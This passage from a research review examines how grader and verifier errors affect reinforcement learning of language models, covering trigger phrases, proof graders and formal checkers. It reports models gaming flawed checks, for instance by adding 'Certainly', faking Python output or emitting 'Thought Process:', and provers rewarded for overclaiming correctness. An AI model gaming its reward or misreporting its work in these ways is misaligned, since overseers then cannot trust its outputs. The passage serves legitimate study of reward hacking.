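Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several kinds of random error, also on Python problems. In one set of runs, they flipped the test results of a whole group with probability p, so that passes became failures and the reverse. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is

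(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

At a flip rate of p = 0.2, the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with flip rates up to 20% scored within one percentage point of the 0.890 it reached without flips, and about two points below it at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

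Flipping the results of individual attempts hurt performance more than flipping whole groups. At a flip rate of 10%, the model's best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 with clean rewards. One likely reason is that when all the rewards in a group are equal, they stay equal after a whole-group flip, so the group still provides no training signal. Individual flips create differences between attempts that are equally bad, and GRPO then trains on those differences.

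None of these errors depends on what the policy writes. The results changed when Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the grader's reward kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of the correct test results, but more of what the smaller one accepted was wrong. The team ran each grader only once, so the comparison doesn't show which property of the smaller grader caused the decline.

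### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

RLVεR treats all flawed attempts as equally likely to pass. To extend the example to unequal pass rates, suppose 5% of attempts are sound and pass 90% of the time, 20% are fluent but flawed and pass 30% of the time, and 75% are clumsy and pass 5% of the time. J is still about 0.8 and the average reward is still about 0.14. But the fluent flawed attempts now average a reward of 0.3, more than twice the overall average, so training makes them more likely. This should reverse once sound attempts become common enough to raise the overall average above 0.3.

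There may be no reversal if some piece of text makes the grader accept anything. Suppose one attempt in a thousand contains such a phrase. J hardly changes, because the phrase is so rare. Yet every attempt with the phrase gets a reward of 1, whether its argument is sound or not, while a sound attempt without it gets 0.9. The outcome depends on how much reward the most highly rewarded kind of flawed attempt gets, which an average error rate can hide.

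*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested such triggers on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose correct answers can always be computed. With an accurate check, the accuracy of two small models rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then built specific errors into the check.

When the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to start its answers with that word. It still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the check instead accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output instead of working out the sum.

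To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages that an accurate check would have given to attempts containing a trigger. They call this average the trigger's conditional advantage. If it is positive, the trigger tends to come with correct work, and learning typically levels off too early. If it is negative and the trigger is common from the start, the policy collapses. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could learn to use them.

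A check with a low false positive rate at the start of training can still fail later. In another test, the check also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, and learning stalled. The team then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by accepting errors in only one direction. The narrower check made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

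False negatives were less harmful. When the check rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both eventually improved at arithmetic. A model can learn to avoid whatever a check wrongly rejects, provided it sometimes produces correct answers that pass, so it would learn nothing on a topic where the check rejected everything.

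Egashira and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately, but Gupta and Joshi cite similar failures with ordinary language-model graders. In one training run, 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted. In another study, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Not every systematic error leads to this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the errors of a test suite that developers use, and registered the main analyses in advance. Zhang trained small programming models on 250 Python tasks. One version had to pass the original tests (about three per task), and the other had to pass a different set (about 105 per task). The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, so these errors were systematic.

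The first version earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new problems, scored with the larger test sets, it did only 0.20 points worse, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. False positives didn't grow as a share of accepted programs over 400 training steps, or over 800 in a follow-up with two other models. A detailed audit suggests that about 48% of the false positives in the main experiment were actually incorrect programs. Many of the rest failed the larger test sets because of problems with those tests.

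The likely difference is that these errors had no common trigger. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is little help with the next. The audit confirmed 55 wrong programs for the task-specific error that produced the most false positives, and no two were the same. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so training seems to have selected existing errors without teaching new ones. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

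A grader that reads proofs seems closer to the keyword experiments than to the leaky tests. If the grader tends to accept "by symmetry" when the tone is confident, a model could earn rewards on thousands of different problems by using the phrase that way.

### Where the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from the different kinds of error they tested. Gupta and Joshi contrast studies that found training robust to random flips with one whose wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. In that study, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

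Some results conflict with the theory more directly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model trained with 40% of questions flipped still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, against 75.9% without flips. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. In another study, which used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original model, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. RLVεR itself predicts that such a penalty can leave some errors in place permanently.

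Even random rewards, for which J is 0, raised one Qwen model's MATH score by 21.4 points. Researchers disagree about whether the gain comes from memorized problems, a side effect of the training algorithm, or something else. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so tolerance of noise may be partly specific to that model family.

The evidence on false negatives is also mixed. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, false negatives mostly delayed learning. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a real answer checker in which correcting false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

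### What the remedies assume and what they cost

The table applies several acceptance rules to the original example, in which 5% of attempts are sound.

| Rule for accepting an attempt | Sound rejected | Flawed accepted | Accepted that are sound | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10% | 10% | 32% | 0.80 |
| One stricter grader | 39.2% | 2.0% | 62% | 0.59 |
| Two graders agree, same errors | 10% | 10% | 32% | 0.80 |
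| Two graders agree, errors correlated at 0.39 | 15% | 4.5% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Two graders agree, independent errors | 19% | 1% | 81% | 0.80 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 2.8% | 2.8% | 65% | 0.94 |

The **stricter threshold** row assumes that the grader gives its highest scores to sound work. Its error rates are the ones Gupta and Joshi cite for one reward model, tested on answers with artificially inserted errors. This grader nearly doubles the share of accepted attempts that are sound, but it rejects four out of ten sound attempts, so the chance that a group of eight contains at least one accepted sound attempt falls from 31% to 22%.

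The losses can also fall mainly on hard problems. One grader in the review rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A stricter threshold also does not protect against a phrase that earns full marks.

Researchers disagree on whether to aim for high precision, the share of accepted attempts that are sound, or for a high J. Gupta and Joshi attribute the first recommendation to Plesner and colleagues, who write that their experiments do not establish a general preference. Neither number is enough on its own. In the table, J is 0.80 in four rows, while precision ranges from 32% to 81%. The stricter grader has almost twice the precision of the original but a much lower J.

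**Weighting by the grader's probability** replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a graded reward. An attempt rated 60% likely to be sound gets a reward of 0.6. A sound proof therefore still gets some reward when the grader is uncertain, but so does a flawed one. The method assumes that 60% of the attempts rated 60% are sound, which can stop being true as the policy changes. In the example, the correct probability that an accepted attempt is sound rises from 32% to 90% when the share of sound attempts rises from 5% to 50%.

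With standard GRPO, the weights may have no effect. If the grader only accepts or rejects, the correct probabilities are 0.32 for accepted attempts and 0.006 for rejected ones, and GRPO's normalization turns these into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The weights matter only if the probabilities take more than two values or the developer leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

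Gupta and Joshi describe a different setting, where the policy's most common answer served as the reference answer. A tool checked the answers with a precision of only 25–39%, but using its verdicts to weight the votes improved results on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers it rejected made results worse.

A related method corrects each reward for known error rates:

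corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J.

In the example, accepted attempts get 1.125 and rejected ones −0.125, so sound attempts average 1 and flawed ones 0. Developers have to apply such corrections after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them. The calculation assumes that every attempt in a class has the same error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that a similar correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. They also report that nobody had tested these methods against errors a policy can exploit.

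**Abstention** leaves doubtful attempts out of the update. With two independent graders, the developer could accept an attempt if both accept it, reject it if both reject it, and drop it if they disagree. The accepted attempts are still 81% sound, and only 1% of the sound ones count as failures, instead of 19%. However, 18% of all attempts go unused.

In practice, abstaining when graders disagree can discard much more data. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those, or 91%, compared with 72% for the majority vote on all items. Abstaining on the rest would have discarded two thirds of the items. A policy may also learn to produce flawed attempts that make the graders disagree, because those attempts escape a penalty.

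Using several graders helps to the extent that their errors differ. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of three reduces both false positives and false negatives. But at the correlation Kohli measured, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent votes. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one with independent errors.

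Zhang's exploratory tests suggest that this problem may grow as policies improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading programs without running them, ranked a correct program above a false positive 89% of the time when a small model had written the programs, but 62% of the time when it had written them itself. A model from another company did about as badly on the same programs, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs rather than from a model favoring its own work. However, the two sets of programs also differ in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed solely to a stronger model having written them.

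**Audits of a sample** bring in information from outside the grader. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone can't reliably reveal false positives. Two training runs can have the same problems, policy and check, even if every accepted attempt is right in one run and some are wrong in the other. Since the check gives the same rewards in both, the policy gets the same updates and the records are identical. A monitor with only these records can't tell the runs apart. Someone who knows more about the task may be able to, but only by using information about correctness that isn't in the records.

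Their remedy uses the true labels of some accepted attempts to push the policy away from false positives. If the check never rejects right answers, the share of accepted attempts is

p = p_right + p_wrong.

The correction moves the model's parameters in a direction that leaves p unchanged to a first approximation, so any fall in p_wrong raises p_right by the same amount. This keeps the correction from simply making all accepted attempts less likely.

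Moya and colleagues tried the correction on a toy task in which a model with half a billion parameters replaced digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each problem came with a hint in which only those two were right. After training with ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed the check but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when the team audited every accepted attempt during training, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The labels were perfect and there was only one trick to discourage, so the result shows that the method can work but not how many audits a proof-writing model would need.

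Egashira and colleagues used reliable labels more simply, replacing the faulty check with an accurate one at regular intervals. Doing this on every tenth training step was enough to overcome most of the early leveling-off, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. The policy usually kept using the trigger, but combined it with correct work.

Audits before training can also find unreliable tests. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and compared the results of the original and the larger test sets. The error rates predicted well which tasks would later produce false positives (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of these false positives. This worked because a more thorough check was already available, but most informal proofs have no such check.

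Audits don't add false negatives if the auditors are right, but they take time from people or better graders. A random sample of 300 accepted attempts has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a flaw that occurs in 1% of them. Finding false negatives takes more work. In the original example, only 5 of the 860 rejected attempts are sound, so an auditor would have to read about 170 rejected proofs to find each sound one. With enough audits of accepted and rejected attempts, a developer could also estimate f(s) directly by comparing how often the grader accepts flawed attempts with low and high process scores. If that rate rose with the score, the gate and the step scorer would share some of their errors.

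## How are models trained to write proofs that no program can check?

An outcome gate needs a check that is separate from the score for the steps, but the steps of a written proof are its result, so any check has to read them. Developers have therefore concentrated on the grader. They train it, check its criticisms, give it reference solutions or run it many times on the same proof.

### Training a verifier

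Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader and a proof-writing model in alternation at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The grader, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof without seeing a reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults, then gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified;
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details;
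- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap.

The team collected 17,503 problems from online archives of mathematics contests and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. Reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for matching their scores:

R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s′ is the verifier's score, s is the expert's, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout.

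This formula doesn't depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose an expert gives the "by symmetry" proof a 0. The verifier earns the full reward if it also gives a 0, even if it objects to the sound first step and misses the error in the second. The team saw this as a critical weakness, because the verifier could invent faults in flawed proofs without losing any reward. The verifier can reach the right score through a bad analysis, just as a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

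*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an untrained verifier that correctly rejected a wrong answer to a problem about packing squares. But its feedback then endorsed that answer and called the reasoning behind it consistent with a known result.

### Checking the criticisms

The DeepSeek team's remedy was a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts scored the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier to reproduce these marks, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark:

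R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The table shows the effect for a proof that deserves a 0, with plausible marks from the meta-verifier.

| Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 and names the real gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0 and invents a fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives 0.5 and calls the real gap minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
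| Gives 1 and finds no fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This works like an outcome gate on the verifier. A well-argued analysis gets no reward if the score it gives is as far as possible from the score a person gave.

The second check raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. This improvement is uncertain, because the meta-verifier that measured it had also supplied the reward. The meta-verifier also has the original weakness, since its training rewarded it for matching the experts' marks, so it could give the right mark for the wrong reason. The team argues that confirming a stated fault is easier than finding one, which should at least make such errors less common.

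### Paying the prover to judge its own proof

The simplest way to train the proof-writing model, or prover, is to reward it with the verifier's score. The team found that a prover asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. The prover writes a proof Y and an analysis Z of that proof, ending with its own score s′. Its reward is

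R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z),

where R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof and

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta(Z).

If the analysis gets full marks from the meta-verifier, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover earns more reward for admitting that a proof fails than for denying it, but writing a better proof matters more. A proof that scores 0.5 earns at least 0.38 however badly the prover assesses it, which is more than the 0.24 that a proof scoring 0 earns with the most honest assessment.

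The formula favors claiming a perfect proof even when the prover is only moderately confident. Suppose the prover estimates that the verifier will give its proof a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. Claiming a 1 then earns an average of 0.24p from the self-assessment, claiming a 0 earns 0.24(1 − p), and claiming 0.5 always earns 0.12. Claiming a 1 is the best policy whenever p is above one half, so a prover that is 60% sure should still claim a perfect proof.

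The reward also measures honesty by the prover's agreement with the verifier, so a prover loses reward when it reports a flaw that the verifier missed. If the verifier overlooks the gap in a "by symmetry" proof and gives it a 1, the prover earns 1.00 for also giving it a 1 but only 0.76 for giving it a 0 because of the gap.

Self-assessment also provides a training signal when every proof in a group fails. If four proofs score 0 and only one response correctly reports that its proof failed, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. Under the standard GRPO formula, that response gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single right answer among four would get. The advantage applies to every token in the response, including those of the failed proof.

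### Replacing human labels with repeated verification

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labeled proofs to keep up. The DeepSeek team automated the labeling as follows:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs m meta-verifications and counts the analysis as valid if a majority confirm it.
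3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives the second check, the label is 1.
5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. The team reports that the procedure's labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

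Running the verifier several times helps catch faults that it finds only some of the time. If one analysis finds a certain gap with probability 0.2, at least one of eight independent analyses finds it 83% of the time. But if the verifier never flags a confident but unjustified "by symmetry", more analyses won't help. The procedure labels the proof 1, and the next verifier learns from that label to accept such proofs. Meta-verification can't prevent this, because it only removes invented faults and doesn't find the ones the verifier missed.

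For the hardest competition problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts marked its proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that a search of this size costs about $3,000 per problem.

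These marks are stronger evidence than the team's comparison on 91 of its own problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, because DeepSeek's verifier judged that comparison. The same kind of model had supplied the prover's rewards. The competition results don't show how much meta-verification, the self-assessment reward and the search each contributed to the model's success.

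### A small prover with a cheap grader

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a prover with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used GRPO in groups of 16. For each of about 5,000 problems, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point rubric listing intermediate goals, mistakes that earn nothing and deductions. One rubric gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for proving that a sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it is periodic, and caps one kind of incomplete proof at 5.

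Partial credit lets the policy learn from differences between failed proofs, but an unjustified step doesn't block the reward. A proof that establishes boundedness properly and then asserts periodicity without justification can keep its first five points. If the other attempts in its group were weaker, it would get a positive advantage, and training would reinforce the unjustified ending along with the sound beginning.

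The grader had to score 1,024 proofs per batch, so speed mattered. Qu and colleagues compared graders by the advantages they produced, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. If a reference grader gives three proofs 7, 3 and 2 points and a harsher one gives them 5, 1 and 0, the scores differ from their group means by +3, −1 and −2 in both cases, so the harsher grader counts as a perfect match.

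They chose GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With the best prompt, its advantages were off by an average of 1.21 points on 438 solutions graded by people. On solutions to the training problems, measured against Gemini 3 Pro's grades, the average error was 1.19 points, compared with 1.16 for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. An error of more than a point is large on a seven-point scale, but the larger model would barely have reduced it.

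Checking the full benchmark in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) with GPT-5.4, a stronger grader than the one used, would have cost about $4,800, or more than $12,000 with all the additional experiments. The researchers instead ran GPT-OSS-120B on their own computers, which took less than an hour. They inspected 17 solutions on which their verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed, and found GPT-5.4 right on 13. In 10 solutions, the cheaper verifier had accepted a proof that left out an important step. Most of these proofs used an approach that could plausibly have worked if completed, but a reward for valid steps should still distinguish them from complete proofs.

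The table shows QED-Nano's scores after each stage of training. The first two benchmarks require proofs, and the third requires only final answers.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added half a point there, well within the variation between runs, and 11.6 points on ProofBench. Gemini 3 Pro graded both benchmarks, while GPT-OSS-20B supplied the training rewards, so tricks that worked only on GPT-OSS-20B shouldn't have raised these scores. But Gemini had also written the training rubrics, so the policy may have learned to meet Gemini's particular grading criteria. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench doesn't depend on how a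 grader judges proofs, but it doesn't show that the proofs were sound either.

Human marking partly supports the results. An experienced evaluator from the team reviewed a sample of proofs and agreed with Gemini on most problems, but found its marking occasionally a little generous. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation for an IMO problem, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. The team found no clear evidence of reward hacking, but a review of a sample by one of its own members can't confirm the size of the gains.

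### How often do graders agree with experts?

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions and inserted errors that should cost a specific number of points. Two experts then graded each solution from 0 to 7. The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa,

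QWK = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / 49.

O_ij is the share of solutions to which one grader gave i points and the other j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

The experts agreed with each other at 0.76, and 85% of their scores were within one point. Every model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and the official marking scheme. Without these, the best model reached 0.53. The next table shows four models that had both the reference solution and the marking scheme. For the majority vote, each model graded every solution 16 times. MABGrader, the team's own method, has the model argue for each possible score and then repeatedly judge how fair the competing arguments are, with more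 judgments for the scores that are hardest to rule out.

| Model | QWK, majority vote | Average error in points | QWK, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 |

With a simple majority vote, three of the four models gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many. One of them was a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, whose grades Qu and colleagues had used as the standard for choosing their grader. The test is small, and it is probably harder than ordinary grading because a solution with an inserted error still looks almost exactly like the reference. But as a prover improves, it should produce more and more flawed proofs that closely resemble sound ones.

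In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to answer yes or no to whether a proof is sound. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of 238 human-marked proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. Accepting every proof would have been right 59% of the time, because 141 of them were sound.

The 8-billion-parameter version was right 76.8% of the time overall, but it was wrong more often on flawed proofs than on sound ones. It rejected only 62% of the proofs that misused unjustified assumptions, 57% of those with incomplete logic and 56% of those with made-up conclusions, or about 57% of flawed proofs when weighted by how common each flaw was. To reach 76.8% overall, it must have accepted about 90% of the sound proofs. If only 5% of a policy's proofs were sound, as in the previous section's example, only about 10% of the proofs this verifier accepted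 would be sound.

Yang and colleagues had a problem similar to DeepSeek's because their reward also depended only on the final verdict. Early in training, nonsensical analyses sometimes ended in the right verdict, and rewarding them could make the verifier collapse within 5 to 10 updates. They added a language model that cancels the reward for analyses with repetition, loops or abrupt conclusions. This takes much less work than meta-verification, but it wouldn't catch a fluent analysis of a fault that doesn't exist.

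### What reference solutions and repeated judgments add

With a reference solution, the grader doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In the olympiad study, the reference and marking scheme together raised agreement by 0.06 on average, but some smaller models did worse with them. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference and made up parts of their response. In Qu and colleagues' tests, adding a reference slightly increased GPT-OSS-20B's average error, from 1.19 to 1.26 points. References and marking schemes seem to help mainly graders that are strong enough to use them.

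Taking the majority vote of 16 judgments improved agreement with the experts by only about 5%, in relative terms, over a single judgment. The team used settings that made a model's answers nearly the same each time, so voting might have helped more if the judgments had been more varied.

Requiring unanimity makes a larger difference because a wrong label gets through only when every judgment agrees on it. To label their training data, Yang and colleagues collected five judgments from three models and kept only proofs on which all five agreed. They divided the data into batches by problem source, model and prompt, had people check samples, and discarded 12 of the 30 batches. In the rest, the labels matched human judgment 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took less than 100 hours, while labeling every proof by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 or more.

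Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, used unanimity for the reward itself. Their 35-billion-parameter policy can consult a textbook while it works on a proof. A language model then compares the proof with a hidden reference solution eight times. The reward is

R = r + β × b × [r = 1],

where r is 1 if all eight reviews accept the proof and −1 otherwise. The bonus b is 1 if the policy successfully used the textbook at least once, and β falls from 1 to 0.25 during training. The unanimous verdict thus serves as an outcome gate for the bonus. Accuracy on held-out problems, as judged by a language model, rose from 51.5% to 79.5%. Without a textbook or a bonus, the same kind of training raised it from 55.7% to 68.5%.

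Requiring all eight reviews to accept a proof also causes more sound proofs to fail. If each review accepts a sound proof 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only 66% of sound proofs pass all eight. A flawed proof that each review accepts half the time almost never passes, but one that exploits a weakness shared by all the reviews still does. Technical faults can also look like strictness. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) examined a system that needed approval from three models. In 10 of 12 verifications, one model returned an error or an unreadable response, which the system counted as a rejection, so no proof could have passed. The panel was useful when it worked. One verifier approved three supposed solutions to an open problem, but another rejected them.

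Strict grading does less harm when a system searches for one good proof than when it trains a policy. Dang and colleagues measured this trade-off by running Gemini 2.5 Pro with different instructions on 1,000 solutions that people had graded. They counted a solution as sound if it deserved at least 6 of 7 points.

| Grader | Flawed accepted | Sound rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt with a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% |
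| Strict prompt, no reference | 17.2% | 26.1% |
| Strict prompt with three attempted solutions | 26.9% | 8.8% |

The strict grader agreed better with people when it had the attempted solutions, but it worked better in the proof search without them. If the search wrongly rejects a sound proof, it tries again and often improves the proof. In training, the same mistake gives the sound proof a low reward and can make the model less likely to write its steps.

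*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader to filter training data rather than in reinforcement learning. A model with a reference solution checks another model's reasoning, cuts it back when it stalls and adds a hint. The finished solution enters the training data only if the grader accepts it in every one of several judgments. The grader sees the written solution but not the reasoning that led to it, so good reasoning can't make up for a gap in the proof. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on this data scored 1.15 out of 7 on olympiad proofs, against 0.97 after ordinary imitation. Three judges gave these scores, and their grades had a correlation of 0.80 with human grades on 90 proofs.

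*Danus* (2026), which describes a system for research mathematics, gives more optimistic evidence. The system's verifier sees only a submitted argument and the facts it cites. The paper reports that the verifier almost never accepted a flawed proof, and that the final human review caught the few exceptions. One theorem rested on 664 supporting facts in chains up to 54 steps long. If each accepted fact had a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a 54-step chain would have only a 58% chance of being entirely sound. The verifier therefore has to be far more accurate than the graders in the olympiad tests. Checking one small fact at a time is probably easier, but the reported results would not include errors that both the verifier and the reviewers missed.

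### When solver and grader settle on the same wrong proof

Many systems improve a proof by repeatedly grading it and revising it in response to the criticism. Dang and colleagues found that this can end in what they call a cognitive well. The solver keeps changing whatever the grader criticizes until the grader rates the remaining flaws as minor, even though the central error is still there. This process involves no training, but like reinforcement learning, it selects for text that the grader accepts.

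The paper cites an example from Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025). For 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, a published solving system produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row. A grader with a reference solution judged most of these proofs completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the problem to a loophole in the grader's instructions. In their own, smaller test, one accepted solution stated that it was incomplete and did not prove the final step. Just as a step scorer finds no mistake in "Thank you," a grader that looks only for false statements may find none in an honest report of partial progress.

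Separate graders may not escape the well if they resemble the solver. *QED* (2026), which describes a different system from QED-Nano, reports that using one model as both prover and verifier led to more false positives, even when the two worked in separate conversations. DeepSeekMath-V2 faces the same risk because each round of training starts the prover from the latest verifier. In training, a shared error could also spread from one problem to many others, although Dang and colleagues documented the well only within single problems.

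To test a doubtful claim in a proof, the system asks a model to state what the proof still needs as a separate conjecture, along with its negation. Fresh copies of the model then try to prove both. They never see the original proof, so the surrounding argument can't make the claim look plausible. For the "by symmetry" proof, the conjecture might be that any expression that treats two numbers alike is largest, for a fixed sum, when they are equal. A fresh copy could refute it with the sum of squares, which is smallest when the numbers are equal.

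On the 30 problems, the full system scored 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version without conjectures scored 34.3%, even when given as much computation on every problem as the full system used on its hardest one. The improvement comes partly from escaping wells and partly from proved conjectures that help the solver complete stalled proofs.

### Proof checkers as the outcome check

A proof checker such as Lean avoids the uncertainty of a grader because its core program, the kernel, tests every inference mechanically, and the proof's fluency can't influence the result. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), explains that acceptance certifies that the formal statement follows, within the system's logic, from its axioms and the libraries the proof uses. For a fixed formal statement, an outcome gate based on the kernel comes as close as possible to the error-free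 gate of the previous section.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose someone translates the claim about x(10 − x) as

for every natural number x, x × (10 − x) ≤ 25.

Lean would accept a proof of this, but the statement leaves out fractions such as 4.5. Using real numbers instead of natural numbers would cover every case, but the statement still wouldn't show that the product ever reaches 25, which is needed to claim that 25 is the *largest* product. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because if a translation accidentally requires x to be both above and below 10, the checker will accept any conclusion.

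Such errors matter especially if the policy translates the problem itself, because proving an easier statement earns the same reward. A developer can prevent this by setting the formal statement before training. For example, experts translated the 2024 IMO problems into formal language before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 tried to solve them. The two systems earned 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal.

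Expert translation is slow, so researchers also train models to do it. A program can check that a translation is valid Lean, but not that it preserves the meaning. Jiang and colleagues mention FormalAlign, a model that scores how well a formal statement matches its informal source. They note that it can reduce human review but can't establish that the two are equivalent. Checking a translation is therefore still uncertain, as informal grading is, but the uncertainty applies to the statement and its definitions, which may take up a few lines, rather than to the proof, which can run to many pages.

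The survey recommends that a person, perhaps with help from a model, review whether the statement and definitions capture the intended mathematics, and that the kernel check the proof. Informal reasoning also helps to find formal proofs, because a language model can sketch an argument in ordinary language, translate its parts into formal language and revise them when the checker reports an error. In research, people must also judge whether a result is new and important, which a formal proof doesn't show.

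Mathematicians have used proof checkers for major theorems, including the Four Color Theorem and the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. These projects took substantial expert work on definitions, libraries and proofs. When translating a whole informal proof would take too much work, a developer could translate only the claims it depends on most, such as the conjectures that Dang and colleagues extract. The kernel would then check those claims, but a grader would still have to judge whether the rest of the proof follows from them.

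## Do step rewards beat training on outcomes alone?

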